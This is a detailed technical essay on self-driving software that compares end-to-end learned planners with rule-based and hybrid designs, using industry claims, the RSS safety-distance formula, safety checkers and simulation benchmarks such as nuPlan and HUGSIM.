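The London company Wayve makes a similar case. Mollman (2025) reports in *Telling Elon Musk 'I told you so' over Tesla's autonomous-driving pivot* that its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said nobody had hand-programmed the speed or lane its car chose. Wayve's system can adapt to new vehicles and cities in weeks, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Elluswamy reports that Tesla first shipped its software in China without any Chinese training data.

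These examples, from recordings Tesla picked, show what a learned system can do but not how often it fails. Elluswamy himself calls evaluation the hardest problem in self-driving. The argument about lost information is strong against a car that passes on only a finished list of objects, but weaker against a design like UniAD, whose parts pass learned features to each other.

An end-to-end model still depends on hand-written judgement. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who work at Tesla's rival Mobileye, say that Tesla had to remove rolling stops from its training data. They point out that somebody has to write the code that selects the data, and that mistakes in that code may be harder to find than mistakes in the car's own software.

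Both companies gain if carmakers, customers and investors accept their argument. Elluswamy told his audience to buy a Tesla. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and is courting carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). End-to-end training also saves labour, because a company needs fewer people to label objects and write the code that connects the system's parts. Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point to Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* He adds that getting the first 90% of a robotaxi's driving right takes much less work this way, but he considers the approach dangerous.

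### The case for structure

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Bias comes from a design too simple to represent the world. Variance comes from fitting the training examples so closely that the system fails on new ones.

Suppose a car's perception system labels every bird on the road "bird, standing still", and the car should wait for 30% of these birds and drive around the rest. A planner that receives only this label will be wrong at least 30% of the time, however much data it trains on, and this kind of error is called bias. A network that receives the whole image could tell which birds to wait for by their legs. But if it has seen only ten birds, and the ones that crossed did so in the rain, it may learn to wait whenever the road is wet. This kind of error is called variance, and more training data reduces it.

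Mobileye accepts some bias in return for less variance by dividing its software into parts, each of which needs far less data than a single network would. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that an end-to-end model also has some bias, because it has to fit on the car's computer. They also recommend training such a model to output a list of objects along with its driving commands, because the extra task reduces the amount of data the model needs.

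A year earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) had made a different argument in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* They wrote that society should have a say, through regulation, in how cars balance safety against delay, so that balance has to be visible. On a residential street with parked cars, for example, driving slowly protects a child who runs out but holds up everyone else. In a planner that minimises expected cost, a regulator can read the penalty for a collision and demand a higher one. A network trained on human driving also balances safety against delay, but it has no explicit penalty for a regulator to read.

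General Motors has reached a similar position. Agarwal (2026), its director of onboard autonomy, compares four designs in *Compound AI*:

| Design | Data needed | Inspecting and validating it | Coping with new places and rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Little | Fairly easy, part by part | Limited |
| Pure end-to-end model | A great deal | Difficult | Good |
| End-to-end model with rules around it | A great deal | Still difficult | Not rated |
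| "Compound AI": joint training, readable outputs and rules | Less than pure end-to-end | Easier, because engineers can test parts | Good |

Agarwal gives no measurements to support these ratings, and the top-rated design is the one GM is building. GM plans to base all its products on it, from simple driver aids to driverless cars. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) makes clear that the company sells the chips, maps and driving systems its argument favours.

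### How much data structure can save

The data argument has a mathematical version. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) set it out in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. ("Sample complexity" means the number of examples that a task requires.)

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate for a car is once in 10 million hours, and engineers want to distinguish a car that meets this limit from one that fails twice as often. In 500,000 hours of testing, the better car has a 95% chance of no failures and the worse one has a 90% chance, so a test without failures barely helps engineers tell which car they have. In general, if ε is the highest acceptable probability of failure, testing requires on the order of 1/ε examples. Training probably requires several orders of magnitude more.

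Dividing the system into parts can reduce this number. A car fails to brake for another vehicle if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it:

*P*(dangerous miss) = *P*(dangerous position) × *P*(miss | dangerous position)

Suppose a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one image in 1,000, and the detector misses a vehicle, whatever its position, in one image in 10,000. If vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, the probability of a dangerous miss is at most one in 10 million. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million images without a dangerous miss. Showing with the same confidence that the detector misses a vehicle in at most one image in 10,000 would take only about 30,000 images without any miss.

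Structure can help with training for a similar reason. Suppose a rare type of tractor appears in view once in 1,000 hours, but directly ahead only once in 100,000 hours. In 10,000 hours of recordings, a detector has about ten tractors to learn from. A network trained only on steering and braking will probably have no useful example, because it learns nothing from a tractor on the verge that the human driver didn't react to.

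The result depends on how independent the failures are. Formally, one failure is *c*-approximately independent of another if

*P*(failure 1 | failure 2) ≤ *c* × *P*(failure 1)

With *c* = 1.1 and three parts that each fail one time in a million, the probability that all three fail together is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can reasonably expect a small *c* for the detector and the dangerous position, because a vehicle directly ahead is close and easy to see. A small *c* is much less likely for two detectors looking at the same scene. With the correlation of about 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues found, two detectors that each miss one object in a million would both miss the same one about 0.6 times in a million, and *c* would be about 600,000. *c* is also hard to measure, because engineers would have to collect many cases in which one detector fails and count how often the other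 fails too, and a million images would contain about one such failure.

The proof also assumes that failures almost never happen when every part works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure, but Tesla's chickens are another. The detector finds the bird and the planner applies its rule correctly, yet the car still does the wrong thing because the list of objects left out the legs. The proof therefore assumes that the failures Tesla and Wayve consider most important are rare, and engineers who want to show that they are again need 1/ε examples.

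It also compares a divided system with a network that engineers can test only as a whole. Tesla's network has extra outputs for vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, which Elluswamy's team uses for debugging. Engineers can test these outputs separately, but a good result is weak evidence about the driving unless they can also show that the steering and braking depend on these outputs. The network might correctly detect a pedestrian in one output but not account for her when steering and braking.

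### A thousand rare cases

An end-to-end model may still become reliable enough if a large fleet keeps finding its mistakes. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz test this idea with an example. Suppose a system fails in 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per hour. Together they cause one failure per million hours. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one per 10 million hours, so engineers would have to remove 900 of the 1,000 cases.

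A million cars that each drive an hour a day drive a million hours a day in total, so at first they encounter one case a day. If engineers fix each case as soon as it appears, 900 fixes at this rate take 900 days. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate around three years.

That estimate assumes a constant rate of discovery, but each fix leaves fewer cases to find. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz don't correct for this, though the correction follows from their own numbers. With *k* cases left, the fleet meets one of them every 1,000 / *k* days on average. The first takes a day to find, the 501st takes two days and the 900th takes almost ten. The total is

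1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or more than six years. The next tenfold improvement, from 100 cases to 10, would take about as long again.

The answer depends almost entirely on how many different cases there are. All three systems in this table start with one failure per million hours:

| Kinds of rare case | Probability of each, per hour | Time to remove 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
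| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 19 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 630 years |

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows which row is closest to real traffic. The number of days also depends on fleet size. Elluswamy says that Tesla's cars can produce 500 years of driving data a day, or about 4.4 million hours. If each of those hours could reveal a failure, the 2,300 days would fall to about 525.

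The calculation also assumes that each fix resolves exactly one case. The time would halve if each fix also resolved one undiscovered case, and it would grow if fixes caused new failures. Each side raises the risk of new failures as an objection to the other's approach. Mobileye warned in a 2023 article that a network can lose old skills when engineers retrain it, while Elluswamy says that a single network with enough capacity avoids the "whack-a-mole problem" of repairing one part and breaking something else.

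Rare cases trouble divided systems as well as end-to-end models, and the example gives no reason to think that divided systems face fewer of them. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz pointed to Waymo as proof that an engineered system can drive safely without a driver, and said that no purely data-driven system had done the same. By June 2026, however, Tesla was running robotaxis with nobody on board in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to Elluswamy. Judging whether they are safe enough requires crash statistics. Wayve's rides through Uber in London began with a trained driver supervising, according to IoT Insider.

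### Choosing part by part

The data argument for fixed rules is strongest where engineers already know how to calculate the answer. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a language model multiplying two large numbers, which does better to call a calculator than to learn long multiplication from examples. The equivalent in driving is the stopping-distance formula. A network could learn the same relationship from recordings, but it might be wrong at speeds that were rare in them, while the formula holds at any speed if the braking rate is right.

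A fixed rule also has to have few exceptions. "Never plan to brake harder than the tyres allow" has none. But a car may need to enter the oncoming lane to get around a puddle, or pass a red light when a police officer waves traffic through. Engineers can write such exceptions into a rule, but the car still needs a learned model to recognise that the officer is waving it through.

One manoeuvre can therefore need both fixed rules and learning. For the pedestrian behind the van, the car can use a formula to calculate whether it can stop and a learned forecaster to estimate the probability that she steps out. The size of the penalty for hitting her is a value judgement, which engineers can write down or have the system learn from training data.

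### How Waymo combines them

Waymo's design mixes the approaches in a model with three parts, two of which interpret the scene. The faster one, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, produces objects along with learned features. The slower one, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, looks at camera images for unusual situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane is physically clear. Both parts send their output to the World Decoder, which forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectory.

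Because Waymo trains these parts together, the encoder can learn to keep details that no engineer listed. According to Understanding AI, Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, and that such a network can still have separate parts. Engineers can use the readable objects to check whether the encoder found everything in a scene, and software can use them to check trajectories while the car drives.

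In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end models had not met Waymo's safety standard for a service as large as its own. Waymo has tried such systems and has more driverless experience than its rivals, so its opinion is worth taking seriously, but it published no test results to support this. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

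The designs may be more similar than the companies suggest. Understanding AI argues that without the Sensor Fusion Encoder, Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. It also found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its supposedly uniform network, though Wayve has published little about what the sub-system does.

### Safety checkers and the RSS distance

A safety checker lets a company use a learned planner without trusting every trajectory it produces. The checker tests each trajectory against limits, such as the edge of the road, the speed limit or a minimum distance. If a trajectory fails, the checker replaces it, usually with braking or simple lane keeping.

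The best-known set of limits is responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye and published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken", into formulas.

For a car that follows another, RSS assumes a specific worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The ego car keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

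*v* × ρ + ½ × *a* × ρ² + (*v* + *a* × ρ)² / (2 × *b*) − *u*² / (2 × *B*)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the symbols have these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | ego car's speed | 20 m/s |
| *u* | speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time | 0.5 s |
| *a* | ego car's highest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | braking that the ego car will at least apply | 4 m/s² |
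| *B* | hardest braking of the car in front | 8 m/s² |

The ego car travels 10 + 0.25 m before it responds. By then it is moving at 21 m/s, so it needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to stop. The car in front stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. The time-to-collision rule would not trigger at any gap here.

If the gap falls below 40.4 m, the ego car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for the first half second. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the ego car never hits the car in front is by induction. The ego car starts from a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, this response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the ego car has stopped. When several road users are nearby, the checker calculates a limit on the ego car's acceleration for each of them and applies the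 strictest one.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the car-following rule prevents collisions, and a method for turning the proven model into program code without losing the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the constants. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m. An ego car that had kept exactly 40.4 m away and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 6 m/s. Engineers could assume that the car in front might stop instantly, but the safe distance would then be 65 m. If they assume that both cars brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 13 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine both how safe the car is and how much it obstructs traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that every such proof covers only a defined scenario. Its example of an excluded event is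 a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it instantly.

RSS also sets rules for when a car is to blame, which is different from minimising harm. On a road where cars have priority, the self-driving car may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out when it is too late to stop, the car is not responsible. On a residential street she has priority, but with the example values of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the car only has to be able to stay half a metre away from a person who is standing still. A car that passes the pedestrian behind the van at 14 m/s, with a metre to spare, would satisfy this. The planner in the earlier section slowed down because there was a 4.5% chance that she would step out, but an RSS checker would not require it to.

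Engineers can add a checker to an existing network. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) wraps five rules around an end-to-end model without retraining it. Each rule returns a limit on the driving commands. The collision rule uses a distance similar to the one in RSS but leaves out the acceleration during the response time, so it gives 35 m in the example above. The rule considers only obstacles on the network's planned path. An earlier kind of rule reacted to anything in a fixed box in front of the car, which made the car brake needlessly for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends.

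*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that checkers can brake abruptly, leave the car stuck and hide the planner's weaknesses. In dense traffic, for instance, other drivers will move into a 40 m gap, and the checker makes the car brake each time, raising the risk of a rear-end collision. Developers can detect a weak planner by counting how often the checker steps in. They can also include the checker in training so that the planner learns to stay within the checker's limits, but the survey notes that such a checker may be harder to certify.

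### When the checker shares the planner's mistakes

A checker can only test a trajectory against the objects it receives. If perception misses the car in front, the RSS formula has no values for *u* or the gap, and the checker approves a trajectory that hits that car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) observes that RSS deals with planning, while the industry still lacks an equally good way to show that perception is safe enough.

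Suppose a planner makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million hours, and perception causes another 10 by missing objects. A checker that uses the same perception and catches 99% of the planner's mistakes leaves 1 + 10 = 11. The total falls from 110 to 11, a factor of 10 instead of 100, and even a perfect checker would leave the 10 caused by perception.

Errors in perceived speed can also make the checker's required distance too short. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* tested a separate monitor that could reliably detect a permanent error in an object's speed only when the error was above about 6 m/s. If the car in front drives at 14 m/s and perception reports 20 m/s, the checker still requires only 40 m instead of the correct 53 m.

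RSS does at least help engineers decide which perception errors matter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that failing to detect an object 50 m off the side of the road doesn't affect safety, because the car's correct response stays the same. Engineers can therefore focus their tests on the errors that would change the response.

Tesla's cars carry two main chips, each with a copy of the same neural networks, and the copies check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but two copies of the same network will usually make the same mistake when they receive the same images. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company builds one model of the surroundings from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar. A checker that uses the second model can catch an object that the first one missed, unless something makes both models fail at once.

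A car with independent sensors also needs a way to decide which one to trust when they disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that if the car brakes whenever a camera, radar or lidar system signals it to, it will brake needlessly about three times as often as with only one of them. Mobileye addresses this by combining a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, a design that is supposed to fail only if at least two of its subsystems fail.

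Waymo describes its checker as separate and independent, but the World Decoder, which generates the trajectories, also generates signals for validating them. At least some of the checker's information therefore comes from the model it checks. Waymo also calls the checker "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may help it judge situations that a distance formula doesn't cover, such as an officer directing traffic. But a proof like the one for RSS covers only fixed formulas, so Waymo has to test how often the learned parts wrongly approve a dangerous trajectory, as it does for the planner. It hasn't published that rate.

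## Comparing rule-based and learned planners in simulation

Companies support their designs mostly with drives they select and tests they don't publish. Researchers can compare rule-based and learned planners more directly by running both in the same simulated traffic, but which one performs better often depends on how they set up the test.

### Conditions for a fair test

An open-loop test gives a planner a recorded scene and compares its output with what the human driver did. The recording continues the same way whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choice moves the simulated car, which changes what happens next. If a planner steers 10 cm too far to the left every second, an open-loop test measures an error of only 10 cm each time, because it puts the car back on the recorded path before each plan. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after ten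 seconds.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently. Look ran sixteen textbook planners through both. In the open-loop test, a Frenet lattice on a reference line came closest to the human drivers' paths, with an average error of 0.74 m. Hybrid A* with an optimization planner had a larger error of 0.87 m, but it scored higher in the closed-loop test, with 41.8 out of 100 compared to the lattice's 34.9.

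Both planners also need the same perception input. If one receives exact positions and the other works from camera images, the test measures perception as much as planning. The other traffic has to react to the test car, because a simulated car that only repeats a recording will drive into a test car that brakes earlier than the human did. Neither planner should choose its trajectories with a copy of the test's scoring formula, since its score would then partly reflect its access to the formula.

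### PDM-Closed and the nuPlan benchmark

The nuPlan benchmark turns recorded drives into closed-loop tests. Planners receive a detailed map and the exact position of every object. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model along the centre of their lane. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements because the designers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

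Each run gets a score from 0 to 100. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and similar qualities, reduced to zero after a serious failure such as causing a collision. In the paper's tests on 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed averaged 92.2. Scores of zero in 35 scenarios accounted for 3.1 of the 7.8 points it lost.

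PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, won the nuPlan competition in 2023. In each cycle it combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 trajectories assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and follows the one with the best score. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in reactive traffic in which PDM-Closed scored 91.6 and three early learned planners scored between 56 and 69. This contradicted a common argument for learned planners, that rules generalise poorly.

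The benchmark suited PDM-Closed, however. The planner had perfect perception, so it never had to cope with a missed pedestrian. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own, and the traffic followed the same driver model that PDM-Closed is built on. The copied scoring function was probably not decisive, because one of Look's textbook planners, which uses its own penalties, scored 90.4 to PDM-Closed's 92.1. Like PDM-Closed, though, that planner relied on perfect perception and had its settings tuned on nuPlan's score.

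### More realistic traffic

Peng and colleagues replaced the rule-based traffic with a diffusion model that had learned from recorded driving. It controls the vehicles that matter most to the ego car, while the rest repeat their recorded movements. Unlike the Intelligent Driver Model, it produces cars that change lanes, cut in and edge around each other. The team tested the planners on a random set of scenarios and on a hard set:

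| Planner | Random set, rule-based traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, rule-based traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned part) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

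Switching to learned traffic put both learned planners' scores above PDM-Closed's on the hard set, but PDM-Closed still led by about two points on the random set. The human drives also scored much higher than before, which suggests the new traffic is more realistic. However, a replayed human drive can't react to anything, so it benefits whenever the traffic stays close to the recording.

Changing the traffic may have replaced one bias with another, because the learned planners and the cars around them now both imitate recorded drivers. The hard set also works against PDM-Closed, because its creators selected scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly. But the old traffic clearly had faults. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) also tested planners among learned traffic. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, they point out that cars following the Intelligent Driver Model can't react to vehicles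 in adjacent lanes. This limitation can hide a planner's weaknesses and distort the rankings.

Planners that used rules again did better on unfamiliar roads. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed roadworks in 17 US cities from dashcam videos. When the other traffic repeated its recorded movements, three learned planners trained on ordinary nuPlan scenarios scored 18 to 33. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 53, and a hybrid version of one of the learned planners scored 57.5. Diffusion Planner, which had done so well in learned traffic, collided in 52% of the scenarios. None of the planners handled roadworks well, partly because the closures forced cars out of the mapped lanes that several of the planners follow.

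### Learned and hybrid planners in 2026

The table compares planners on nuPlan with rule-based traffic. The first column of scores is for the 1,118 standard scenarios and the second for the hard set.

| Planner | Type | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| RAD | Mostly rule-based | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| LAD | Learned, with a language model | 78.4 | 70.8 |
| GRID-Planner | Learned, diffusion | 82.6 | 71.2 |
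| CaRL | Learned, reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned, self-play | 93.8 | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | Hybrid | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | – |

A learned planner's performance depends heavily on how it was trained. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports some of the best results for a diffusion-based planner, yet it scores almost ten points below PDM-Closed on the standard set. *CaRL* (2025) explains that imitation planners score 85 to 90 when other cars repeat their recorded movements, as in training, but struggle to adapt to cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Planners that practise in simulation do much better. GIGAFLOW, the policy from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, outscored PDM-Closed without training on any nuPlan data.

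Hybrid planners score highest, but their scores don't show how much the network contributes. Diffusion Planner scores 82.8 on the standard set by itself and 92.9 after hand-written rules refine its output. Gong and colleagues therefore left planners with such rules out of their comparison.

The hard set is also a limited test of learning, because many of its scenarios were hard only for a planner that couldn't change lanes. Ghosh and colleagues, who built the language planner LAD, also built RAD, a version of PDM-Closed that can change lanes and looks for new paths at every step. RAD scored 80.5 on the hard set, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. On interPlan, which adds obstacles and other unusual situations to nuPlan scenarios, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42. LAD alone scored 40 there, and RAD and LAD together scored 74. RAD isn't purely rule-based, though, because it also considers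 typical trajectories taken from human driving.

Some of the differences in the table may come from the controller rather than the planner. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one, LAD's score on the standard set rose from 78.4 to 82.5.

### Textbook planners with UniAD's perception

All the nuPlan results assume perfect perception. *Look* tested whether textbook planners still do well when they depend on the imperfect perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model that detects and forecasts other road users before it plans. It kept UniAD's perception and forecasting but replaced its final planning step with each of sixteen textbook planners. These planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and estimate of the drivable area, but no detailed map. Like UniAD's own planner, each sent six points to the same controller.

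The test ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, renders new camera images as the car moves and adds other cars. The car starts each run at 1 m/s, and the run ends when the car collides, leaves the route, reaches the end of the route or runs out of time. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for safety and comfort. Look used 436 scenarios and didn't tune the planners on any of them.

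UniAD's learned planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven lower, so being rule-based was not enough to beat it. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The worst combination scored 26.2, and the best, hybrid A* with an optimization planner, scored 41.8. Selecting the highest of sixteen scores biases the result upward, but this gain was about seven times its standard error, and RRT* with the same optimization planner scored 41.0.

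The gain depended on what the inserted car did:

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Approaches head-on | 12.5 | 30.3 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses | 22.0 | 37.1 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several of these | 21.1 | 30.9 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| No inserted car | 59.3 | 67.4 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
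| Steers at the ego car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios. The textbook planner, which searches for a way around such cars, hit it in 13. When another car steered at the ego car, the forecasts missed the turn, and the outcome depended on timing. In the textbook planner's worst losses of this kind, UniAD's planner drove faster and had passed before the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in its way.

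The textbook planner started more slowly than UniAD's planner, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s, but its slower start doesn't explain the whole gain. It gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 points in those where it was much slower over the first four seconds.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception network, so *Look* attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and the test can't show whether perception or planning was at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided hitting a car but didn't finish the route.

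The experiment covers only one end-to-end model, published in 2023, and newer ones may plan better. WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, ahead of the best textbook planner. It beat that planner on the easy and medium scenarios but did worse on the hard ones (30.6 against 34.8). Since WA-JEPA doesn't use UniAD's perception, its higher overall score doesn't show that it plans better.

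HUGSIM may also give inflated scores to planners that search for a way around obstacles, because it doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which does penalise this, the same textbook planner scored only 84.0 on the standard set in reactive traffic.

### Measured gains from hybrids

Le Large and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner that already includes some hand-written post-processing. Their system, Mosaic, has a checker that rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds if other road users kept their present velocity. If both planners' trajectories pass, Mosaic compares them with this formula, in which every term lies between 0 and 1:

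score = safety × (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 14

A further factor penalises standing still. Suppose both trajectories have full marks for safety and comfort. The cautious one has 1.0 for time to collision and 0.6 for progress, and the faster one has 0.7 and 1.0. Their overall scores are 0.857 and 0.850, so the car follows the cautious one. If the checker rejects both, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

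The team tested the checker and the combination separately on the 1,118 standard scenarios:

| System | Driving score | Collisions it caused | Runs with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's checker | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's checker | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no checker | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
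| Both planners with the checker | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The checker prevented collisions, while combining the planners only raised the driving score. The original planners had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. Much of the safety gain therefore came from a stricter rule, which would have helped either planner alone.

Le Large and colleagues found that no planner could have avoided ten of the 16 remaining collisions. In five, the run began during or just before an unavoidable crash, and in the other five the recording contained false or unstable detections. If the same ten were among the original 25, the checker reduced the avoidable collisions from 15 to 6. However, Mosaic's formula is modelled on nuPlan's score, so its record driving score has the same weakness as PDM-Closed's. The simulated cars behind Mosaic also follow the Intelligent Driver Model and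 rarely hit a braking car, so the test is a poor measure of the rear-end collisions that hard braking might cause on a real road.

In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hand-written optimization to improve the trajectories of VAD, an existing end-to-end model. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Their program generates several variations of VAD's trajectory and discards any that would bring the car within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position. If none is left, the car follows the centre of its route.

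Collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9. Because the cars also travelled further along their routes, collisions per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.2 to 5.6. The team had added a forward radar that limits the car's speed and triggers emergency braking, so the improvement doesn't come from better planning alone. On 36 of the routes, removing the radar and the rest of the new speed and braking control raised collisions from 10 to 16.

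A car can also have few collisions because it stands still. When the team removed the formula's reward for progress, collisions on those 36 routes fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22.

### Obeying traffic signs

A planner can avoid collisions and still break the law. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 5,800 simulated scenes in which obeying a sign requires a decision. In some, a sign forbids the shortest route to the destination. A planner succeeds if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

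Standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, and rule-based planners did barely better than learned ones. The Intelligent Driver Model succeeded in only 7% to 9% of cases because its formulas don't account for signs. CaRL reached its destination in 74% of cases, more than any other standard planner, but had the lowest success rate when success also required obeying signs.

Smirnova and colleagues then added explicit sign rules to the same planners, such as braking before a stop line. The planners' success rates rose to between 64% and 80%. They also trained PlanT-2, a learned planner, on successful drives by these rule-following versions, which raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. When they hid the meaning of the signs from the trained planner, its success rate fell to 15% on a sample of the scenes, which shows that it had learned to use them.

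The standard planners scored low mainly because they had no rules or training for signs. After training, PlanT-2 broke the target rule in only 3.4% of cases, and most of its failures were from not reaching the destination. The planners are also told which signs are present, so the test doesn't measure how often a car would overlook or misread one.

### What simulation cannot show

Perception may make mistakes on simulated images that it wouldn't make on real ones, or avoid mistakes that it would make on real ones. UniAD's perception was trained on real images but ran on rendered ones in HUGSIM. Some of the 131 runs in which both planners crashed may therefore have ended that way because of the simulated images.

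Simulators can also hide computing delays. The improved version of VAD took about 0.23 seconds to compute each step, but Bench2Drive pauses the simulated world while the planner runs. On a real road, a car at 14 m/s would travel 3.2 m in that time.

The case of the pedestrian behind the van would be especially hard to test, because HUGSIM inserts only cars, and nuPlan would replay her recorded movements even if the ego car slowed down to let her cross. A planner that relied on her waiting would pass whenever the recorded pedestrian had waited.

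These benchmarks also don't show how often a planner would crash in ordinary traffic. The 1,118 standard nuPlan scenarios last about 15 seconds each, for a total of 4.6 hours. Even if a planner completed all of them without a collision, its crash rate in similar situations could be as high as about one every 1.5 hours, at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios also contain more turns, lane changes and close encounters than an average drive, so engineers can't convert the results into a crash rate for public roads.

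## Measuring reliability on public roads

Besides testing in simulation, engineers have to count how often their cars crash on real streets. They depend more on counting when the software is a trained network, because they have to run it on many examples and count its mistakes, whereas they can check a hand-written rule largely by reading it.

### Reviewing code and testing networks

Reviewers compare a program with its specification, a statement of what it must do. If the specification says the car must be able to stop within the clear road ahead, a reviewer can find the formula for this rule in the code and test it at its limit. With 30 m of clear road and the response time and braking used earlier, the program must accept a speed of 17.2 m/s and reject 17.3 m/s. The same formula applies at every speed, so a few such tests are strong evidence that the program follows the rule at other speeds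 too.

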